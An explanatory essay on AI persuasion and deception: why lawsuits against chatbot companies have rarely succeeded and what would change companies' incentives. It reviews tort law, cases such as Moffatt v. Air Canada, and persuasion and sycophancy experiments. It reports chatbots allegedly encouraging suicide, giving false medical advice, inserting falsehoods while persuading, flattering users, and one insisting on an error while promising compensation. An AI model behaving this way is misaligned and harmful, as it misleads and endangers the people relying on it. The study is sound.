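# Why lawsuits over AI persuasion and deception have rarely succeeded, and what would change companies' incentives

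## What is a claim over AI persuasion, and what would count as success?

A lawsuit over AI persuasion is a claim that an AI system, usually a chatbot, changed what somebody believed or did, that harm followed, and that a company should be held responsible. Some users, and the families of some who died, allege that a chatbot gave false medical advice, reinforced a delusion or encouraged a suicide. Other claimants never used the system and sue because it told people something false about them. The best-known cases are in US courts, and nearly all date from 2023 or later.

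*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) considers prohibiting persuasive AI, labelling it, making it truthful, and providing legal remedies. It argues that if people deceived by an AI system could actually obtain compensation or a court order, companies' incentives could change dramatically, and companies could become much more hesitant to deploy persuasive systems that are not truthful. Burtell and Woodside knew of no major liability case that had succeeded.

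The argument depends on a gap in the market that Burtell and Woodside describe earlier in the paper. A company already has a commercial reason to stop its system from stating obvious falsehoods, because users who catch them lose trust in the product. That reason disappears when the falsehood is hard to spot, and a plausible falsehood may even be profitable. Liability would make companies pay for the falsehoods that users miss. A company's expected liability is the total harm multiplied by the share of it that the company has to pay for. If its system does $10 million of harm and it ends up paying for a hundredth of that, its expected liability is $100,000, and it may reasonably decide to change nothing. Burtell and Woodside offered no evidence for their prediction, and hardly any existed in 2023. They also named an obstacle to regulation that applies to lawsuits too. Many organisations release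 their models openly, so anyone with rented hardware can run a copy, and a person deceived by such a copy may find nobody worth suing.

Their remark about the absence of successful cases has held up better than one might expect from the number of lawsuits. In November 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *tracker of tort lawsuits v ai companies* (2025) listed six product liability suits and six defamation suits in the United States. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI alone by June 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported 13 new complaints against the company in two days of October, eight of them from state attorneys general. As of mid-October 2026, there was no public report of a court awarding damages against a developer because its chatbot talked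 a user into harm. Several claimants have nevertheless gained something by going to court, so whether the remark still holds depends on what counts as success.

### Persuasion, falsehood and deception

Persuasion means changing what a person believes or does through communication, whether the statements are true or false. Suppose a shopper with high blood pressure asks an online pharmacy's chat assistant about a cold remedy. The assistant truthfully replies that the shop's own brand has the same active ingredient as the famous one at half the price, and she decides to buy it. The assistant has persuaded her without saying anything false. Suppose it then adds that the remedy is safe for people with high blood pressure, when the decongestant in it can raise blood pressure. This statement is false, but it persuades nobody if the shopper is a nurse and ignores it. Deception, in the ordinary sense,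 also requires an intent to mislead. A pharmacy manager who knew of the danger and set up the assistant to deny it in order to clear old stock would be deceiving the shopper.

With a language model, the purpose is usually missing, or at least very hard to find. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that these models compose text by predicting likely next words, and that for people who rarely appear in the training data the result can be a statistical best guess. In one example, an older version of ChatGPT produced the false claim that a court had found Lemley himself liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He had written academic articles on the subject, which may be where the association came from. Nobody at OpenAI meant to mislead anyone about him, yet the false sentence reads exactly like a true one. Burtell and Woodside accordingly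 define AI persuasion without assuming any intent. The term "untruthful system" likewise covers any AI system that often states falsehoods, whether or not it can be said to intend to deceive.

They also borrow a narrower standard from Owain Evans and colleagues, under which a system should avoid falsehoods that it could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. This is close to the standard of care that negligence law already applies to people.

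Some of the gravest suits are about persuasion more than falsehood. Zane Shamblin's parents sued OpenAI in November 2025 after their 23-year-old son died by suicide. According to McGuireWoods' summary of the complaint in *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT validated and romanticised his suicidal thinking, which is encouragement rather than a false statement about the world. They also allege one plain falsehood, a safety message about handing him over to a human when no human was there. A rule aimed only at untruthful systems would cover that message but might miss the rest of the conversation.

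It also matters which company a claimant sues. The developer builds the AI model, and the deployer puts an AI system in front of users. The pharmacy in the example is a deployer, and the developer is the company that built its assistant's model. OpenAI is both when somebody uses ChatGPT. A deployer knows its customers and writes the assistant's instructions, while the developer controls the training. Claimants sometimes sue other parties too. Megan Garcia, whose teenage son died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot on the Character.AI service, also sued Google and the service's two founders. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on her case, the judge let her claims against them go forward partly because she alleged that Google had given the service significant assistance while knowing of the harms.

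### What a claimant has to prove

Most of these suits rest on tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation. The most common tort is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A negligence claimant has to prove all four elements, duty, breach, causation and damage, each as more likely than not. A suit that a Florida pastor filed in 2026 shows what each involves. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often couched in spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

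Duty is a legal obligation to take care towards people in the claimant's position. Judges usually decide whether it exists, so disputing it is a good way for a defendant to try to end a case early. The pastor typed his questions into OpenAI's product himself, but the link between company and victim is weaker when someone else was the user. A woman who is suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

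Breach means taking less care than a reasonable company would have. A wrong answer does not prove it, since even a carefully built model makes mistakes. The pastor therefore needs evidence about how OpenAI tested the system, what it knew and what it could have done. The Shamblins allege, more specifically, that OpenAI accumulated extensive information about their son's suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT kept giving him validation and guidance that increased the risk.

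To prove causation, the pastor must show that he would have sought care sooner without the chatbot's answers, and that earlier care would have prevented the embolism or made it less serious. Damage is easy for him to prove but harder for someone who lost only money, because US courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss in an ordinary negligence claim. Someone who believed a falsehood but came to no harm has no claim.

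Claimants therefore tend to plead several routes at once. The details vary from state to state, but the main alternatives to negligence look roughly like this:

| Route | What the claimant must show | In the pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A false statement of fact; a speaker who knew it was false, or did not care, and wanted the listener to rely on it; justified reliance; loss | The manager knew of the danger and had the assistant deny it |
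| Negligent misrepresentation | False information that the defendant gave carelessly; reasonable reliance; loss, usually financial | The pharmacy never checked the assistant's answers, and the shopper paid for tablets she cannot take |
| Defamation | A false statement of fact about the claimant that reached someone else; at least carelessness, or for public figures knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard for the truth; harm to reputation | The assistant tells shoppers that a rival brand failed a safety test, and the rival sues |
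| Product liability | A product with a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings; an injury that the defect caused; in the strict form, no proof of carelessness | The shopper falls ill and argues that the assistant was itself a defective product |
| Consumer protection statutes | An unfair or deceptive business practice; private claimants usually need a loss as well, while state attorneys general often do not | The pharmacy advertised that pharmacists check every answer, and they do not |

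Fraud claims fit badly when nobody at the company knew of the particular falsehood before the system produced it. Strict product liability avoids this problem because the claimant does not have to prove the company's state of mind or carelessness. Most US states recognise it, as *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes, but the court must first accept that a chatbot is a product. The Shamblins plead both negligence and strict product liability, and add a consumer claim that OpenAI in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence.

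In the consumer protection suits, the main alleged falsehood is often something the company said about its product. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight attorneys general chiefly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and also of falsely presenting ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable. A state can make that case without proving that any given answer was false. But Burtell and Woodside identified a gap in this kind of protection in 2023. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, does not evaluate "puffery", such as a boast that a product is the best ever, presumably because customers recognise it as sales talk. They may take the same boast far more seriously from an assistant they have learned to trust.

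### How a US civil case runs

A case begins with a complaint, in which the claimant states the alleged facts and the legal grounds for suing. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the alleged facts don't support a legal claim. California's state courts call the equivalent a demurrer. At this stage, the judge assumes the factual allegations are true and hears no evidence, so the two sides argue about legal questions, such as whether a duty exists, whether a chatbot can be a product, and whether some immunity applies.

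If any claim survives, discovery begins, and each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. In an AI case, this may be the claimant's first chance to see chat logs, safety tests and internal warnings. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants without a trial when the evidence leaves no factual dispute for a jury. Any remaining claims go to trial, where a jury normally decides the facts and the amount of any damages. The judge can still reduce the award or set it aside, and the loser can appeal. The process often takes years.

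Courts also group similar cases to save effort. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court put twelve cases against OpenAI under joint management, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Grouping cases does not decide whether anyone is liable. The parties can settle at any stage, and most US civil cases end without a trial.

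### Four kinds of success

News reports tend to describe any good day in court as a win, which covers four quite different outcomes.

The most modest form of success is surviving a motion to dismiss. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck continue a defamation suit over statements by Google's former chatbot Bard. One of his theories is that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and his source is the chatbot itself. Adams declined to discard the theory before discovery, "sensational as that theory may be", according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The bar at this stage is low, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The claimant has no redress yet, but the company now faces legal bills and may have to open its files, which gives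 it a reason to negotiate.

A settlement can pay a claimant without any finding that the company did wrong. *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (Open Class Actions, 2026) reports that the parties in Garcia's suit and four related ones settled in principle in January 2026, on confidential terms and with no admission of liability. The settlements may well give the families redress. Their effect on the rest of the industry is harder to judge, since other companies don't know what the settlements cost and other claimants get no ruling to cite.

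An injunction is a court order that forbids the company to repeat particular conduct. The company faces a penalty if it disobeys. Courts can grant an injunction provisionally, long before a full trial. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, did so when it barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries. An injunction protects the claimant from further harm but does not compensate for harm already done.

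A damages judgment is a court's ruling that the company is liable and must pay a stated sum. It is public, other claimants can point to it, and the company has to pay once appeals are over. Burtell and Woodside probably had this in mind, and their word "major" excludes small awards such as the one in 2024, when a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The closest large American example involves social media. In March 2026, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*, a California jury awarded one user $6 million against Meta and YouTube, half of it in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. New Mexico had won $375 million from Meta a day earlier, but in civil penalties, which go to the state rather than to users.

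## Do more persuasive AI systems tell more falsehoods?

The prediction that liability would make companies hesitate assumes that they lose something by being truthful. If the most truthful chatbot were also the most persuasive, a company that wanted to influence its users would already have good reason to build it, and lawsuits would change little. Experiments since 2025 suggest that some methods of making a chatbot more persuasive do make it less accurate. But the falsehoods seem to be mostly a by-product of these methods, so a company could probably avoid many of them without losing much persuasive power, unless it wants people to believe something false.

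### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest body of evidence comes from three experiments that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In these experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also used another model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims that the models made. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

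The researchers tried several ways of making the models more persuasive. The simplest was to tell the model which strategy to use. Of eight strategies, the most effective was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also trained some models further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. A third method used a reward model, a second AI model that predicts how far a reply will shift the listener's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. Finally, the researchers compared two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but that OpenAI had trained differently.

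| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3, average across models | −16 for the March 2025 GPT-4o (78% to 62%) |
| Further training on persuasive conversations | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| Reward model chooses each reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
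| Instruction to use fabricated information | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 |

Asking the models for facts probably made them less accurate because it led them to make more claims. With that instruction, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and a model that has to produce that many may run out of well-supported ones. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with all the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. It would make about 22 claims per conversation instead of 6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%, which works out to six or seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

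### Whether the falsehoods do the persuading

These results fit two explanations. Falsehoods might persuade better than truths, since an invented statistic can be as striking as the argument requires. Or a model might make more mistakes when it makes more claims. The researchers used the instruction to fabricate to test between these explanations, and it did not increase persuasion. The test was weak, because the share of false claims hardly rose. But the rest of the data also showed no sign that extra false claims helped, once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

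Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) revisited the question with newer models and much stronger human competition in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, AI systems beat every group of human persuaders. On UK policy issues, they moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had paid time to prepare and could win £1,000. When the researchers restricted the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Under this restriction, it made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37.

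The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between the groups in this study. The number of accurate claims alone explained 75%, which suggests that the false claims also helped persuade people. Participants were very bad at spotting false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders, so a company's model can be persuasive without being especially untruthful.

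If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, a company gains nothing by inventing facts when it has enough real ones. But checking claims costs money, and the company probably loses little by leaving false ones in. This supports Burtell and Woodside's argument that users punish only the falsehoods they catch.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a main experiment with 1,242 participants, in which quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten questions with two options each. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People working alone got 70% right. Scores were 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55% when it argued for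 the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects in both directions, with scores of 78% and 62%.

Deception looks slightly more effective here, at 15 points against 12, but truthful persuasion had fewer answers to change. On balance, Claude corrected about two-fifths of the answers that people would have got wrong and spoiled about a fifth of those they would have got right. Its advantage over human persuaders also shrank by about a point with every question. Participants who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one went along with Claude 61% of the time afterwards, down from 73%. They could become more sceptical because they already knew some of the answers, whereas somebody asking about unfamiliar symptoms usually doesn't know the answer.

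How much persuasive power a company loses by keeping its chatbot truthful depends above all on what it wants people to believe. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. Chatbots that were allowed to lie could raise belief as well as lower it, and participants reported more trust in AI after talking to one that promoted the theory. Instructing the chatbots to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies. Debunking doesn't seem to require lying. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade lowered belief in conspiracies by 11.6 points, about as much as one that was told to persuade. A company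 with a good product therefore gives up little by keeping its chatbot accurate, while a company selling a supplement that doesn't work could lose most of its sales pitch.

AI systems can also have considerable influence while making only accurate claims. A researcher quoted in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) points out that accurate claims can still mislead by omission. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, found that an AI agent could steer experts without misleading them even in this way. They asked 50 specialists to analyse data with an agent that favoured one of two defensible methods, chosen at random, and made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose the option the agent favoured in 86% of the analytical decisions.

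### The commercial appeal of flattery

Most companies want users to like their product but have no interest in winning political arguments with them. Wanting to please users is a more ordinary incentive to depart from the truth. It can encourage sycophancy, which is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken belief or praising a bad plan.

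In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The updated version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

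Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's standard tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users, completed the release on 25 April and began a full withdrawal three days later. It also disclosed that it had mostly used its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stated inventions) to track progress rather than to block releases. It promised to treat both problems as reasons to hold a model back, even when users like it.

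The withdrawal shows that a company can react within days and without a court order. But this flattery was blatant enough to become major news, and the company might not have withdrawn a milder form. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that milder forms were common. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

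They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot. The flattering one left them about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, participants rated flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and rated their own likelihood of returning 13% higher. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy. They may well be right, but the experiments measured only whether people intended to return. The other chatbot was also critical of participants, so some of the preference for flattery may reflect a dislike of criticism.

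By contrast, *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, found that users lost trust in a chatbot that agreed with them about facts at the expense of accuracy. Both findings could be right, since people can notice when a chatbot endorses a wrong fact but can't look up whether they were right to shout at their brother. If so, flattery works best where users are least able to check it.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

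Most of these experiments paid people to have a focused conversation on a topic the researchers had chosen. In ordinary chatbot use, the topic has to come up on its own. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the impressive laboratory results have not translated into real-world persuasion, and the best field experiment so far gives his argument some support.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever it came up naturally. Another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation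 moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

This is reassuring about elections, but less so about the people who are suing. An economic policy may rarely come up in eight weeks of conversations, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain, or tells it that he wants to die, has raised the subject himself and may return to it every night.

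It is also unclear how much chatbots persuade people without being told to. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instructed to argue a side changed people's political views, while the same models without those instructions had no detectable effect. But in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which studied spoken conversations about feminism with 616 people, opinions shifted even when the AI was not instructed to persuade.

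Changing an opinion is also different from changing behavior. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, while one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new donation. The effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Fading matters less when the harm comes from a single decision, such as putting off a visit to the doctor.

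The link between persuasion and falsehood may be weaker when AI is trying to change what people do rather than what they think. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in earlier work, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated, and conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. If packing in claims doesn't sell a product, a company has less reason to tolerate the errors that come with it. They also cite an experiment in which AI persuaded people to make purchases, but none of the experiments described here measured how accuracy affects a purchase or a medical decision. All of them report average effects, which reveal little about the rare cases of serious harm in which a lawyer has to prove that the conversation was the cause.

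## Can a user sue over a falsehood an AI system told them?

A user who suffers a loss by acting on a chatbot's false statement can sue for fraud or negligent misrepresentation. Fraud rarely fits an AI system's mistakes, but a negligent misrepresentation claim has succeeded against a company whose chatbot misinformed a customer about the company's own prices. That claim is weaker when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about chest pain, and plaintiffs in the most serious cases have relied mainly on other claims.

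### Where fraud breaks down

Suppose the online pharmacy's assistant states that a cold remedy is safe for people with high blood pressure, and this time the shopper believes it, takes the tablets and falls ill. The model produced that statement without any manager planning it.

The shopper can easily prove a false statement of fact, since the chat log records the exact words. Many harmful conversations contain no such clear statement. Encouragement isn't a statement of fact, and courts usually treat predictions and advice as opinion. They make exceptions when the speaker claims expertise that the listener lacks, which may help a user whose chatbot interpreted blood tests like a doctor.

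Proving knowledge is a much bigger obstacle. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of US case law that courts often follow but that has no legal force of its own, a speaker commits fraud if he knows or believes his statement is false, lacks the confidence in it that he expresses, or knows he lacks the basis he claims for it. A developer knows from testing that its model will produce some falsehoods, but not that it will give this shopper this particular one. She could argue instead that the company knowingly released a system that sounds certain when it has no basis for certainty. That argument is stronger, but the company can reply that it disclosed this in the notice under the chat window. She would do better with evidence that the pharmacy had received complaints about the same answer and left the assistant running.

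A company has no mind of its own, so courts treat it as knowing what its employees and other agents know. Here, no employee wrote the sentence or read it before the shopper did. The model cannot count as the company's agent, because the law does not recognise it as a person. That leaves the engineers, who knew the general error rate, and perhaps somebody in customer service who knew about the complaints. Claimants sometimes ask courts to combine what different employees knew, but many US courts require at least one person to have had the dishonest state of mind.

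Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute over cryptocurrency trades that computer programs had made with each other. The court considered what the programmer knew from the time the program was written until the trade. This made sense because the program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The engineers behind a language model can't foresee its sentences in that way.

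Fraud also requires that the speaker intended the listener to rely on the statement, or at least had reason to expect it. The pharmacy wants shoppers to act on its assistant's answers, but it can't intend to mislead them with a sentence nobody knew about. This element therefore tends to fail when the knowledge element does.

The shopper would have less trouble proving reliance and loss. Victims of fraud may generally rely on a statement without investigating it, unless they know it is false or its falsity is obvious to them, as it might be to a nurse. The shopper's medical bills are evidence of loss.

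Courts, however, require unusual detail in fraud complaints. Under the California appeal court decision *Tarmann v. State Farm* (1991), a plaintiff suing a company for fraud must name the people who made the statements, describe their authority to speak, and say what they said, to whom and when. A chat log records what was said, to whom and when, but doesn't name a person who said it.

### Carelessness instead of dishonesty

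Someone suing for negligent misrepresentation doesn't have to prove that anyone was dishonest. Section 552 of the Restatement covers someone who fails to take reasonable care and supplies false information in the course of business or in a transaction in which he has a financial interest. So the shopper could ask whether the pharmacy had tested its assistant on common drugs and conditions.

In exchange, section 552 restricts who can recover and for what. It covers only financial loss, and only if the supplier provided the information to guide others in their business transactions and the claimant justifiably relied on it. The claimant must also belong to a limited group that the supplier meant to guide, directly or through somebody else, and must have lost money in the kind of transaction the supplier had in mind. These limits keep one careless statement from creating liability to an unlimited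 number of people. In *Gutter v. Dow Jones* (1986), for example, Ohio's Supreme Court rejected a claim by an investor who had bought bonds after the Wall Street Journal misreported how they were trading.

A developer can argue that its chatbot resembles the newspaper because anyone may consult it about anything. A user can answer that the newspaper printed one sentence for all its readers, whereas the chatbot wrote its reply for one person who had described the decision they faced. The user's argument seems stronger, at least where the user had told the chatbot the purpose of the question. But it doesn't help the Florida pastor, because he was not conducting a business transaction when he asked about his dizziness.

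The Restatement has a separate rule for physical injuries, section 311. Someone who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical harm that results when another person reasonably acts on it, even without a business transaction. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), where school officials had recommended a former colleague without mentioning accusations of sexual misconduct. The rule fits bad medical advice fairly well. But an injured user can often bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim instead, without having to identify a false statement and show that believing it was reasonable.

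### An airline and its own prices

The best-known successful claim came from Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved passengers. Its chatbot stated that a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, which barred requests after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at full price, C$794.98 out and C$845.38 back, and applied for the reduction within days. The airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but would not pay the refund.

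Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Neither side used a lawyer, and there was no oral hearing. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt had not used the term. That claim requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss.

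Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a description often misattributed to the airline, and called it "a remarkable submission". The defence would have been strange even for a human agent, since companies are normally responsible for what their agents tell customers on their behalf. Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information on its site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

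Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a customer, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It also claimed that its contract terms protected it, but it never produced them. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference he calculated between the full and reduced fares. Interest and the tribunal's fees brought the total to C$812.02.

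The decision doesn't bind any court, and lawyers differ over how much it adds. Steve Hedley (2024), in an email to other scholars of private law titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considered it a milestone, though also an incremental step from earlier law about pre-programmed tools. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish whether the chatbot used a language model or was itself a pre-programmed tool.

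It was also about as easy as such a case can be. An airline knows its own refund rules, customers have no better source for them, and the airline wants customers to rely on what it tells them when they buy tickets. The loss was simply the difference between two fares. Moffatt was suing the deployer, so the tribunal did not have to decide what the chatbot's developer owed to anyone. If Moffatt had asked the same chatbot whether it was safe to fly a week after surgery, most of these advantages would have disappeared.

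### A chatbot that promised to pay for its mistakes

A Chinese case from 2025 had the opposite outcome. A user asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it insisted that it was right. According to City News Service, it then said, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan". It also suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, and admitted the error only when he showed it official admissions documents. He then sued the developer, which also ran the service, in that court for 9,999 yuan, or about $1,400.

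The court dismissed his claims, and neither side appealed. The fullest account in English, CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates the ruling to December 2025. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, gives January 2026, but the court had already announced on 29 December that the judgment had taken effect.

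The court held that the chatbot's promise of compensation did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding commitment of its own. It also found that the chatbot was not the company's agent or messenger, and that nothing showed the company had programmed it to offer compensation. Because such systems are unpredictable, the court concluded, the user could not reasonably treat the offer as coming from the company.

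The court applied the ordinary fault standard to the false information instead of strict product liability, because it classified generative AI as a service. CTILS explains that Chinese rules require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy but do not require them to guarantee it. The court found no fault because the company had used standard technical measures and displayed prominent warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also found that the user had suffered no actual harm.

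The two decisions are hard to reconcile on whether a chatbot's statements count as the company's own. Rivers held that a company is responsible for everything its chatbot tells customers, which would seem to include a statement about what the company will pay them. The Hangzhou court refused to attribute such a statement to the company. Yet the user would probably have lost in British Columbia too, since he had not given up anything in reliance on the chatbot's answers. His case is therefore poor evidence of what would happen to someone with a real injury. The Hangzhou court indicated that AI services for healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements. It remains open how that would apply to a general-purpose chatbot that many people happen to use for health questions.

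### What a warning does

Almost every chatbot carries a warning. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), from the Florida pastor's case, quotes ChatGPT's warning as "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." Such a warning can help a company because it is evidence that the company took some care, and it makes a user's reliance on any given answer look less reasonable. Both points mattered in the Hangzhou case. A warning also helped OpenAI defeat the defamation claim in *Walters v. OpenAI*, although the person who had read it was not the plaintiff.

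A general warning still doesn't identify which answers are wrong, and the experiment with expert persuaders suggests that users will rarely spot the errors unaided. A user who checked every answer would have little reason to use the chatbot. Users may also give less weight to a notice at the bottom of the screen than to a later, personal reassurance about a specific worry.

OpenAI has reported that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), so it can hardly argue that it did not expect people to seek medical advice. It can still argue that they should not have trusted the answers. In the overdose suit, the parents of 19-year-old Sam Nelson allege that he died after ChatGPT told him to take a lethal combination of kratom and Xanax. They also allege, according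 to Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026), that he once assured his mother that ChatGPT "had to be right" because it had access to everything on the internet. That is strong evidence that he relied on it, but a court would still have to decide whether his reliance was reasonable.

The weight courts give to warnings affects what companies will do about falsehoods. A warning costs almost nothing, so if one is always enough to avoid liability, a company that fears lawsuits will improve its warnings and leave its accuracy alone. But users have less reason to check anything if warnings never count. The Hangzhou court took a middle position. For professional questions that bear on someone's safety or property, it expected a conspicuous warning at the appropriate time and place, which is more demanding than a permanent line of small print.

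### Which losses the law compensates

Even a user who proves a careless falsehood and reasonable reliance may have suffered the wrong kind of loss. The details vary between US states, but the general pattern is this:

| Loss | Usual position in US tort law | In the pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical injury or death | Negligence and product liability both cover it, including medical bills, lost earnings and the pain and distress that come with the injury | The shopper has a stroke |
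| Financial loss alone | Ordinary negligence usually does not cover it; fraud and negligent misrepresentation do, within their own limits | She has paid for tablets she cannot take |
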